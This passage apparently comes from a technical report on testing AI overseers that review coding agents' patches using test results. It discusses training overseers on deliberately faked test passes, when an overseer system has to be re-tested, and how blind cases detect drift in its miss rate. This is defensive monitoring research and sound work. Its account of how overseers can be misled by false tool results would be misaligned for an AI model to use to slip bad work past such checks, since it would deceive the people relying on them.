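Training overseers on corrupted tool results is mostly a proposal. The experiments by Yang and colleagues on question-answering models produced small gains at best, and some versions reduced accuracy a lot. The exercises could also teach the wrong rate of corruption. If half of the bad patches in training came with a faked pass, an overseer that learned this rate would give a pass a likelihood ratio of 1.46. With honest tests the ratio is 3.17, so the overseer would discard good evidence. The developer could keep corrupted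 results rare in training, or state the expected rate in each exercise and vary it so the overseer learns to adjust. In either case, the final test should report accuracy with honest results separately from the share of false results the overseer accepts.

### When to test again

Swofford and colleagues argue that performance data for one method don't apply to another, and that an analyst who departs from the procedure is no longer using the tested method. Even a small edit to an overseer's instructions could count as a new method, but not every change requires a complete new test. The table is an inference from how the patch calculation works.

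| Change | What it can affect | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New overseer model, further training or new instructions | The reading's error rates and their overlap with the tests' errors | Run the whole system again |
| New test suite or tool version | The tool's error rates and the same overlap | Run the new tool, and reuse the stored blind readings |
| New coding agent or type of work | The share of good patches and the kinds of fault, and so every rate | Collect and label new patches, then run the whole system |
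| New formula for conflicts, or new costs | Only the final decisions | Recalculate them from the stored results |

The second row assumes that the overseer records its reading of the patch before it sees any tool result. If it sees the patch and the results together, a new tool may change the reading too, so the old readings can't be reused. The last row assumes that a program applies the formula. If the overseer instead settles conflicts at its own discretion, it has to be run again.

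Some changes come without notice, such as when a company updates a model without changing its name or an agent's users start giving it harder tasks. Blind cases can reveal these changes, but slowly. Suppose the system normally misses 18% of bad patches and the rate rises to 30%. With 50 known bad patches a month, expected misses would rise from 9 to 15. An alarm set at 15 misses would go off by chance in about 3% of normal months, and it would catch the change in its first month only about 55% of the time. Over three months, 45 misses instead of the expected 27 would leave little doubt that the rate had risen.
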